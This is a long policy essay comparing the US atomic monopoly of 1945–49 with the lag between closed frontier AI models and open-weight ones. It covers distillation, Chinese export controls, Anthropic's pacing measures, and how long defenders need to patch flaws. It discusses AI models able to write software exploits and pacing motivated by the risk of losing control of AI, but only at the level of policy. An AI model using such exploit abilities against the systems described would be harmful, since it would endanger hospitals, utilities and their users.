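### What shortened the lead

By Burr's account, spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without them, the Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it. The CIA's estimate would still have been off by at least two years.

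The American government itself published some of the information that helped the Soviet Union. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had supported publication, partly to show officials and scientists what they could safely discuss, and he wrongly thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. He then had a passage about an unexpected reactor fault removed from the second edition. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period written for people working on AI policy, Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

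Soviet scientists had other advantages too. They had begun nuclear research during the war, according to a study of Soviet scientific journals described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. After the war they recruited German specialists, and unlike the Americans, they knew from the start that a bomb would work. Gordin thinks the forecasters' biggest mistake was to judge the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal times. Stalin could force the country to build a bomb however much civilians suffered.

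### No agreed purpose

In May 1945, Stimson set up a committee to advise on atomic policy, and its members and advisers disagreed about what to do with the monopoly. Bush and Conant wanted to share scientific information through an international organisation with the right to inspect laboratories everywhere. Groves, who expected the lead to last 20 years, saw it as a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to build bombs as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The committee tentatively recommended staying ahead while seeking an agreement.

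Stimson came to think it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or in 20 than whether it was a "willing and cooperative" partner when it did. He made this argument in September 1945 in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, where he also proposed approaching Moscow directly and accepted that this might mean the Soviet Union got the bomb a little sooner. Some of the officials who discussed his proposal thought he wanted to give the bomb away.

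### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The most detailed plan for sharing control came in March 1946. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, led the group that drafted it for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. The Acheson–Lilienthal report held that inspection alone would not stop a country from cheating. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own every uranium mine and run all the dangerous plants. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no country would be far ahead. The United States would hand over its own facilities and bombs in stages.

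The report relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in material that would make the fuel useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. Groves and other critics correctly doubted at the time that this would work reliably.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Under Baruch's changes to the plan, no country could veto a violator's punishment, which might include an atomic attack, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium. Oppenheimer and others thought these changes would wreck the plan, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's timeline *Liminal 1946* (Restricted Data, 2013).

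Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

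### Could Stalin have agreed?

The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought Baruch's plan was fundamentally unfair. He wrote in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. The plan asked it to disclose its progress and supplies before the United States gave up anything. If the Americans then walked away, they would have learned a lot about the Soviet program at little loss to themselves.

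A fairer sequence might have improved the chances of an agreement, but many historians think Stalin would still have refused. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on work by David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, among others, which shows that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and hostile to foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

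Inspection was itself a problem because any system open enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several factors were each probably enough to cause it. They add that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

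The more hopeful view depends on different leaders being in power. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe think Franklin Roosevelt would probably have handled atomic policy differently from Truman, but that might not have helped. In 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb in preparation for an agreement. Craig and Radchenko think Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

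### A small stockpile and a great deal of secrecy

If the aim was military advantage, the United States was slow to build one. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, according to Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the numbers it actually had:

| Year | American bombs |
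|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The air force therefore did not reach its minimum until about the end of the monopoly. Byrnes had also hoped the bomb would do more for American diplomacy, but by late 1945 he had noticed that it was not making the Soviet Union any easier to negotiate with, and for a time he supported international control himself. According to Holloway, a committee set up by the military chiefs reported in May 1949 that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

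Secrecy made planning harder. A war plan from January 1946 assumed the air force had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Curtis LeMay, a senior air force general, complained that his staff could not plan to deliver weapons whose number and design they weren't allowed to know. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few bombs there were.

The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put atomic energy under civilian control but kept much of this secrecy. It created a legal category of "restricted data" and set a maximum penalty of death or life imprisonment for spying on it. By then, Soviet agents had already passed on much of what Soviet scientists needed. Many Americans believed that a single "atomic secret" would keep the bomb safe as long as nobody gave it away. Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was industrial, but they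 had little success in persuading people.

### Detection and civil defence

The best preparation was a system for detecting foreign tests. In September 1947 the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the job to the air force. Many policymakers opposed the programme because they were sure of the American lead. But some officials wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and by spring 1949 aircraft were routinely collecting dust from the upper air.

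On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces. The detection network had raised 111 alerts before, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. Further flights, rainwater samples and laboratory analysis confirmed that the source was a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to within a few days. Truman announced the news on 23 September. If the air force had planned around the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb, the network might not have been ready.

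Civil defence hardly got beyond planning. In 1948 an office under the defence secretary recommended a permanent national agency, but Truman did not create one until December 1950, 15 months after the Soviet test. One successful test did not give Stalin a usable arsenal, however. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. The United States therefore still had some time to protect its cities after the monopoly ended, which made the delay less dangerous.

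### The argument for preventive war

Some people thought the United States would waste its monopoly unless it used or threatened force. Generals including LeMay, Henry Arnold and Carl Spaatz, along with several prominent writers and journalists, favoured force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. He thought a conflict was bound to come eventually and would be far worse once both sides had atomic weapons.

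Truman's government never adopted the idea of preventive war. The public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Gentile writes that striking first also went against a strong American ideal, so even leaders who supported preventive war were often vague about it. The practical objections were at least as strong. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs and little idea where the Soviet nuclear plants were. The Soviet army would probably have responded by occupying much of Europe, and millions of people would have died.

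The mistaken forecasts may have helped keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more alarming estimate of Soviet progress and better information about Soviet plants could have made a strike a realistic option. Officials who believed they had until 1953 or later felt no need to decide. A more accurate forecast would have helped people planning defences, but also those who wanted a war.

### What would count as waste?

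The United States probably had little chance of securing international control of nuclear weapons during its monopoly, so it didn't waste much of one. It could have made a fairer offer earlier, but there is little evidence that Stalin would have accepted it.

Whether the United States wasted its monopoly militarily depends on the date. Until 1948 it had too few bombs for a decisive attack, but it had 170 when the Soviet Union had just tested its first, and 1,169 by 1953. Its advantage therefore lasted for years after the Soviet test. The United States failed to turn that lead into a political settlement, though it's hard to say what settlement a larger stockpile would have produced.

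The strongest case that the United States wasted its monopoly is that it did too little to prepare for a nuclear rival. The government wrote NSC 68, its plan for a massive military build-up, in April 1950, partly in response to the Soviet test, according to Burr. It could have done much of that thinking earlier, since every serious forecaster expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb eventually. A 1945 memorandum in the State Department's published records estimated that this would take four to twenty years and recommended that the estimate guide American policy. The range was correct, but one war plan still assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956.

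### How far the comparison with AI goes

Gordin argues that the Soviet bomb should have been much easier to forecast than artificial general intelligence, because the Americans were watching one country and already knew how the technology worked. Forecasting when an open model will match a known closed one is closer to forecasting the Soviet bomb. Even then, a leader's forecast can be a misleading deadline, as Anthropic's was in June 2026 for models like Mythos. Gordin adds that corporate secrecy now divides up the evidence as military secrecy did then. Ord (2022) studies the atomic bomb to inform AI governance, and also examines cases where secrecy backfired.

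Other writers focus mainly on the failed treaty. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, and that an AI agreement should make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted controls may be more achievable than one powerful authority with a monopoly on superintelligent AI. Both focus on who controls the most advanced systems, a frontier target, and say less about stopping criminals from misusing a fixed ability.

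The comparison is much weaker for misuse. American officials worried about one rival government, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. Bombs also stayed expensive. By the end of 1964, 19 years after the first test, only five countries had exploded one. According to Gordin, no country has ever built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project. Toner contrasts uranium, which remains hard to get, with AI abilities, which get cheaper every year. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, and that far more people already have the technology and the knowledge behind it.

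The defences also differ. Nobody could fix a city's vulnerability to an atomic bomb in advance, as Mozilla's programmers fixed flaws in Firefox. The United States came to rely on deterrence, which requires knowing who attacked and being able to hit back. A hospital can't deter an anonymous criminal that way, but it can finish much of its defensive work before an attack, without the attacker's agreement.

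The detection network is the part of this history that applies best to AI. It took far less effort than a treaty or a war, worked without Soviet cooperation and did not depend on anyone correctly predicting the year of the first Soviet test. AISI and CAISI do something similar when they test new open models, with the advantage that they can download the model and examine it directly, while the network had to infer a bomb test from radioactive debris.

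## What changes the length of the lag, and what remains of the plan if it shrinks?

The lag shrinks when developers of open models can copy the leaders or improve a model that is already public. It grows when they lack chips or money, or stop publishing weights. A five-month lag is just long enough to fix newly found software flaws and install the repairs, provided nobody is late. If the lag were one month, few organisations would finish in time, and if there were no lag, they would have to rely on defences they had already built.

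### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed cause of a short lag. It lets the developer skip much of the work of finding out how to solve the problems the stronger model answered. The leading American companies forbid customers from distilling their closed models.

In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Axios reports. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for about two months by then, which is probably long enough to collect its answers and use them in post-training, but not to build a whole model from them. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, because two models that learned from the same web pages will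 often respond alike.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that copying doesn't explain most of the progress. It came near Mythos Preview in cyber ability within five months, even though Z.ai could hardly have collected Mythos Preview's answers in bulk, because Anthropic never put that model on general sale. Z.ai could still have used distillation, though, by training GLM-5.3 on answers from GPT-5.5.

If distillation matters a lot, the lag should grow when closed developers block it, as Anthropic has tried to do with Fable 5 since June. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thinks the lag has begun to grow and that Chinese companies are falling behind. Raschka's estimate of 93 days for the best open model in December does not show an increase. But he used a different method from the earlier estimates, and developers can still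 distil other closed models.

Distillation can't remove the lag entirely, because a developer has to wait until it can use the stronger model, then collect its answers and train on them. The lag would reach zero only if developers of open models made the discoveries themselves or a leading developer published its own weights.

### Getting more out of a published model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, but post-training, which is much quicker than building a new base model, made GLM-5.3 about twice as good at developing exploits.

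Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could have tried the same thing, although few groups have Z.ai's training data, skill and computing power. A test on the day an open model comes out therefore shows only the minimum that people will eventually be able to do with it. If a water company learns that a new open model can't complete a network attack, it should treat this as a reason to hurry, since someone may be able to complete one with the same weights two months later.

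### Published research and stolen weights

Published research helps followers catch up too. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and every leading language model now builds on it. The leaders have become more secretive, but this hasn't always gained them much time. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, yet in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came close to matching it, at a thirtieth of the cost according to Epoch AI. Much of the help can come from knowing that a method exists, as it did for Soviet physicists after the United States used the atomic bomb in 1945.

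Theft of model weights would shorten the lag more than anything else if the thieves posted them online. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 partly to improve the security of its weights, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. No successful theft from a leading company is publicly known, so theft has probably done little to shorten the lag measured so far.

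### Scarce chips and withheld weights

American controls on chip exports have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although Chinese companies are finding ways round them. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks both the best chips and enough data to build a competitive frontier model. But Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely caught up in quality.

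Both may be partly right, because matching an existing model takes fewer chips than building the next one. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. These figures are mostly longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for open models, perhaps because Sacks and Amodei had unreleased American models in mind.

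Chip shortages could also shorten the lag, because a company with too few chips to serve millions of customers may prefer to publish its model's weights and let customers run the model on their own machines.

Rising costs at the frontier lengthen the lag more predictably, because followers with fixed budgets have to wait longer to match the leaders. Higher costs also make it harder for a company to justify giving a model away.

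If the main publishers stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow until someone else released a better open model. Raschka put Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier in December. If the Chinese companies stopped and others kept releasing models about as far behind the frontier as Ergo, the lag might settle near six months instead of three.

### China's draft export controls

China's government could make that decision for its companies. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all (商务部, 2026). The consultation ran until 15 November, and companies must register certain exports in the meantime.

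The draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of several conditions. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three: at least 10^26 calculations in training, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The draft could also restrict an AI agent that can break a job into 20 or more steps with a set level of accuracy. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

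The size condition would miss some dangerous models. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights, far below the limit. The top-ten condition is more likely to cover such a model because it moves with the frontier, but for the same reason it would stop covering an ability once ten better models existed.

The controls are much lighter for open-source releases. They exempt anything already public, so the open versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are unaffected. New releases would need a licence, but in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson promised an automatic one, granted more or less on filing. It is unclear how this would apply to an open model that is good at writing exploits, which might also fall under the ban on malicious-code technology.

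An automatic licence would still tell the government what a company was about to publish, and officials could later use the licensing step to impose a wait. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *The Straits Times* that Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026). So far it has given companies permission. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to release models as open source.

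China could still restrict its open-weight models or keep supporting their release. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that tighter rules might be imminent as GLM-5.2 and similar models closed the gap. Reuters reported the same month that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that in a July speech Xi Jinping both praised open source and called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

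If Beijing did stop open releases, foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, which the draft does not restrict. Attackers would then have to send their requests through a company that could read the requests and close the attackers' accounts.

### Slowing the frontier

A company can slow down by holding back a finished model or by training the next one later. Holding back a finished model keeps rivals from distilling it, and gives defenders more time if they can use the model in the meantime, as Glasswing's partners did. But the delay can make the published lag look shorter. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to defenders immediately and puts it on sale in April, and an open model matches it in August. The lag from the public launch is four months, but those defenders had the model for seven months before the open one matched it.

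Training later can give followers time to catch up. Suppose a leader would have reached a dangerous ability on 1 March and an open model on 1 August, and the leader then arrives six weeks late:

| Case | Leader reaches the ability | Open model reaches it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 March | 1 August | 5 |
| Delay, and followers don't depend on the leader | 12 April | 1 August | 3.6 |
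| Delay, and followers copy everything from the leader | 12 April | 12 September | 5 |

In the second case, defenders who wait to see what the leader's model can do lose six weeks. In the third, everyone gets six more weeks before the ability spreads, but only people who act on a forecast can use them. The real effect is probably between the two, since followers do some of their own research and copy some.

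Anthropic has now tried both kinds of delay. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Rojas adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

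The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is probably small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can use better methods than a November run would have.

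A delay of two or three days is too short to help a hospital that needs six weeks to install a fix. But if the estimate is right, it gives followers only two or three days to catch up, so defenders lose almost no warning time. Other American companies might not delay at all, and Amodei writes that they are rarely more than a few months apart. The warning comes when the first of these companies reaches an ability.

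Amodei's other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates are much larger for these waits, if companies keep to them throughout a period in which AI speeds up its own development:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
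|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a very uncertain forecasting model, and the milestones are far more advanced than writing a software exploit. Even so, a 60-day wait would be long enough for the median organisation to install a fix if the developer gave defenders access to the new model during the wait and they found the flaw in the first two weeks.

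Critics think Amodei's steps are far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

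Their disagreement with Amodei is mostly about losing control of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce that danger if developers used it to study how models behave. The extra time would help people preparing for misuse only if open models slowed down as well, which is another reason an agreement with China would help them more than a delay at one American company.

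### The plan at four different lags

The table below shows which defences would be ready in time at each lag. It assumes that defenders immediately get access to the first closed model with a dangerous ability, and that attackers must wait for an open model with the same ability. The preparation times come mostly from the record of software repairs and DNA screening.

| Defence | Time needed | 12 months | 5 months | 1 month | None |
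|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups, payment checks and stored masks already in place | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install an existing fix on one machine | 9 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Install an existing fix throughout an organisation | 43 days | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Report a flaw, fix it within 90 days and install the fix | 133 days | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Phase in DNA rules that officials have already written | 11 months | Barely | No | No | No |
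| Write and phase in new DNA rules without missing deadlines | 14 months | No | No | No | No |
| Agree an industry code | 19 months | No | No | No | No |

A lag of twelve months would mainly help organisations that are slow to do ordinary repairs. If no open model had come near Mythos Preview until April 2027, then by late October 2026 developers could have fixed all the open-source flaws that Anthropic had confirmed by May. The median organisation could have installed those fixes by early December, leaving four months for slower ones. A hospital that takes eight months to adopt a new security tool would also be ahead of attackers using open models, but a new law or industry code would still come too late.

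The lag in 2026 was about five months. Reporting a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix take 133 days if developers use the full customary 90 days, which leaves 19 days for finding and checking the flaw. Fixes for the flaws Anthropic reported in April could be installed on that schedule, but fixes for those it reported in July could not, unless developers worked much faster than they had to.

If the lag shrank to one month, a few well-staffed companies would still benefit. Mozilla shipped its 271 Firefox fixes in April, so users who updated promptly would have been safe from those flaws even if an open model had arrived in early May. Volunteer developers would have gained almost nothing, because they had fixed few of the reported flaws by late May. Nearly all defenders would also lose any lasting advantage over attackers. A defender who takes a month to install each new model would only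 match attackers, and the slow hospital would be about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index.

With no lag, attackers and defenders would get access to new AI capabilities on the same day. A browser maker with its own source code, a large security team and automatic updates might still fix some flaws before attackers could exploit them. The safety of a power company with 20-year-old controllers would depend on whether it had already disconnected them from the internet.

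A defence that misses the deadline is still worth finishing. Society is exposed for roughly

months exposed = adaptation time − lag

with a minimum of zero. An industry code that takes 19 months leaves people exposed for 14 months if the lag is five months, and for 19 months if there is no lag. A law that takes four years leaves them exposed for 43 months or 48. Losing the lag therefore makes a surprisingly small difference to the slowest defences, which were going to be late anyway. It matters most for work that takes between a few weeks and five months, which includes most software repair.

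This calculation is reassuring only for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud. A terrorist needs just one successful attack, which could happen in the first month of exposure as easily as in the last.

### Preparing with little or no lag

Acting on forecasts is the most direct replacement for a lost lag, because the warning time from a forecast is added to whatever lag remains. If defenders get a specific forecast nine months before any model has an ability, and the lag is five months, they have 14 months in all. That is enough to write and phase in DNA rules if officials meet their deadlines. Defenders would still have nine months if there were no lag.

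Developers sometimes make such forecasts themselves. In June 2026 Axios reported that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, had said the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. A company's boast is weak evidence, but if a security team had believed him, it would have started work two months before GLM-5.3 came out.

Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's earlier trend, so a defender who thought there were nine months left would have had only two. False alarms also do harm, because an official who spends money on a threat that never arrives may get less funding the next time.

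General defences, such as offline backups and calls to confirm large payments, don't depend on the forecast or the lag. Their main drawbacks are expense and inconvenience, but they also leave gaps where a threat is best met with a specific defence. A backup helps a water company recover from an attack but doesn't fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

Developers of open models can create a short window by holding back the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks. The hold would have to last at least 43 days for the median organisation to install existing fixes, and about four and a half months if it also had to cover the usual 90 days for writing a fix. A company that waited that long could lose customers to a rival that published sooner, so long holds would probably need a shared rule. China's registration system could become one. But a hold does little good unless the developer gives the model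 to the people who need to make repairs, and small organisations would again be the easiest to leave out.

Developers and governments can also restrict the most dangerous abilities directly. They could leave hazardous biology out of training data, keep models with certain skills closed or stop some training runs. Amodei wants the government to be able to block public releases and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), he has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but thinks governments should test all powerful models. The same article cites a *New York Times* report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Rules for open models alone would not affect their use of closed ones.

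Such restrictions prevent some useful research, take access away from some defenders, and give more power to whoever decides on them. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects contested judgement calls, because testers still can't measure the risks reliably.

### Does a vanishing lag call for restriction?

Some people conclude that if society has no time to adapt, it must prevent dangerous models from existing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using current, safe applications. Since neither country trusts the other, much of the proposal is about how to check that both obey. The researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, but they also cite misuse as a danger.

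This argument is strongest for abilities against which no quick defence exists, such as helping a novice make a pandemic virus.

Others think a short lag shows that restriction is hopeless. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias calls a pause implausible because Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion weights that runs on a single graphics card, is as good at programming as the best models of a year ago. The claim about Qwen is one reader's judgement, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that small models match the frontier within about a year. Restrictions on American models may also weaken defenders without slowing anyone else. One security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see which attacks are coming, and feared that limiting them would leave defenders less able to anticipate Chinese models.

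The Qwen example is good evidence against trying to deny people last year's AI abilities. It is much weaker evidence against limiting the next generation of models, because small models often learn from large ones, and a pause would leave them with no new large models to learn from. Small models could still improve through better methods, but more slowly.

Which side is right depends largely on why the lag vanished. If a few developers of open models had caught up by spending as much as the leaders, governments would only have to deal with those few, and an agreement could work. If copying and post-training had become so cheap that hundreds of small groups could match the frontier, inspectors would have to find all of them. In 2026 the best open models still came from a few companies. But GLM-5.3 got much better at exploits in two months without a new base model, which suggests that a limit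 on large training runs would miss some important progress.

### A lag that only looks short

The published lag could fall to zero even as the leading companies pulled further ahead, because nearly all the estimates compare public models. If the leading American companies stopped releasing their best models, open models would soon match the best public closed one. For example, if the lag were four months and the companies released nothing new for six, open models would have caught up with the best public closed model by the end of that time, but might still be four months or more behind the companies' unreleased models.

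Defenders could draw two wrong conclusions from this. A government might think there was no lead left to share and give up on early access for hospitals and power companies. Or it might assume that the public models were the most dangerous in existence, then have very little warning when a company finally released a more dangerous one. Anthropic's pause on general releases makes both mistakes more likely, although it may be wise for other reasons.

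Chinese groups may also have very good models that they keep private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios this was "quite possible". If so, the date of the best open release is a poor guide to what Chinese military hackers can already do, and the companies they are likely to attack have less time than the published lag suggests.

Better records of unreleased models would help with the American half of the problem. Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and that independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If the evaluators also recorded when a model first passed a particular test, such as writing a complete exploit, AISI and other testers could measure the lag from that date instead of from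 the public launch. The companies would have to let the evaluators share the dates with defenders, even when the models stayed secret.
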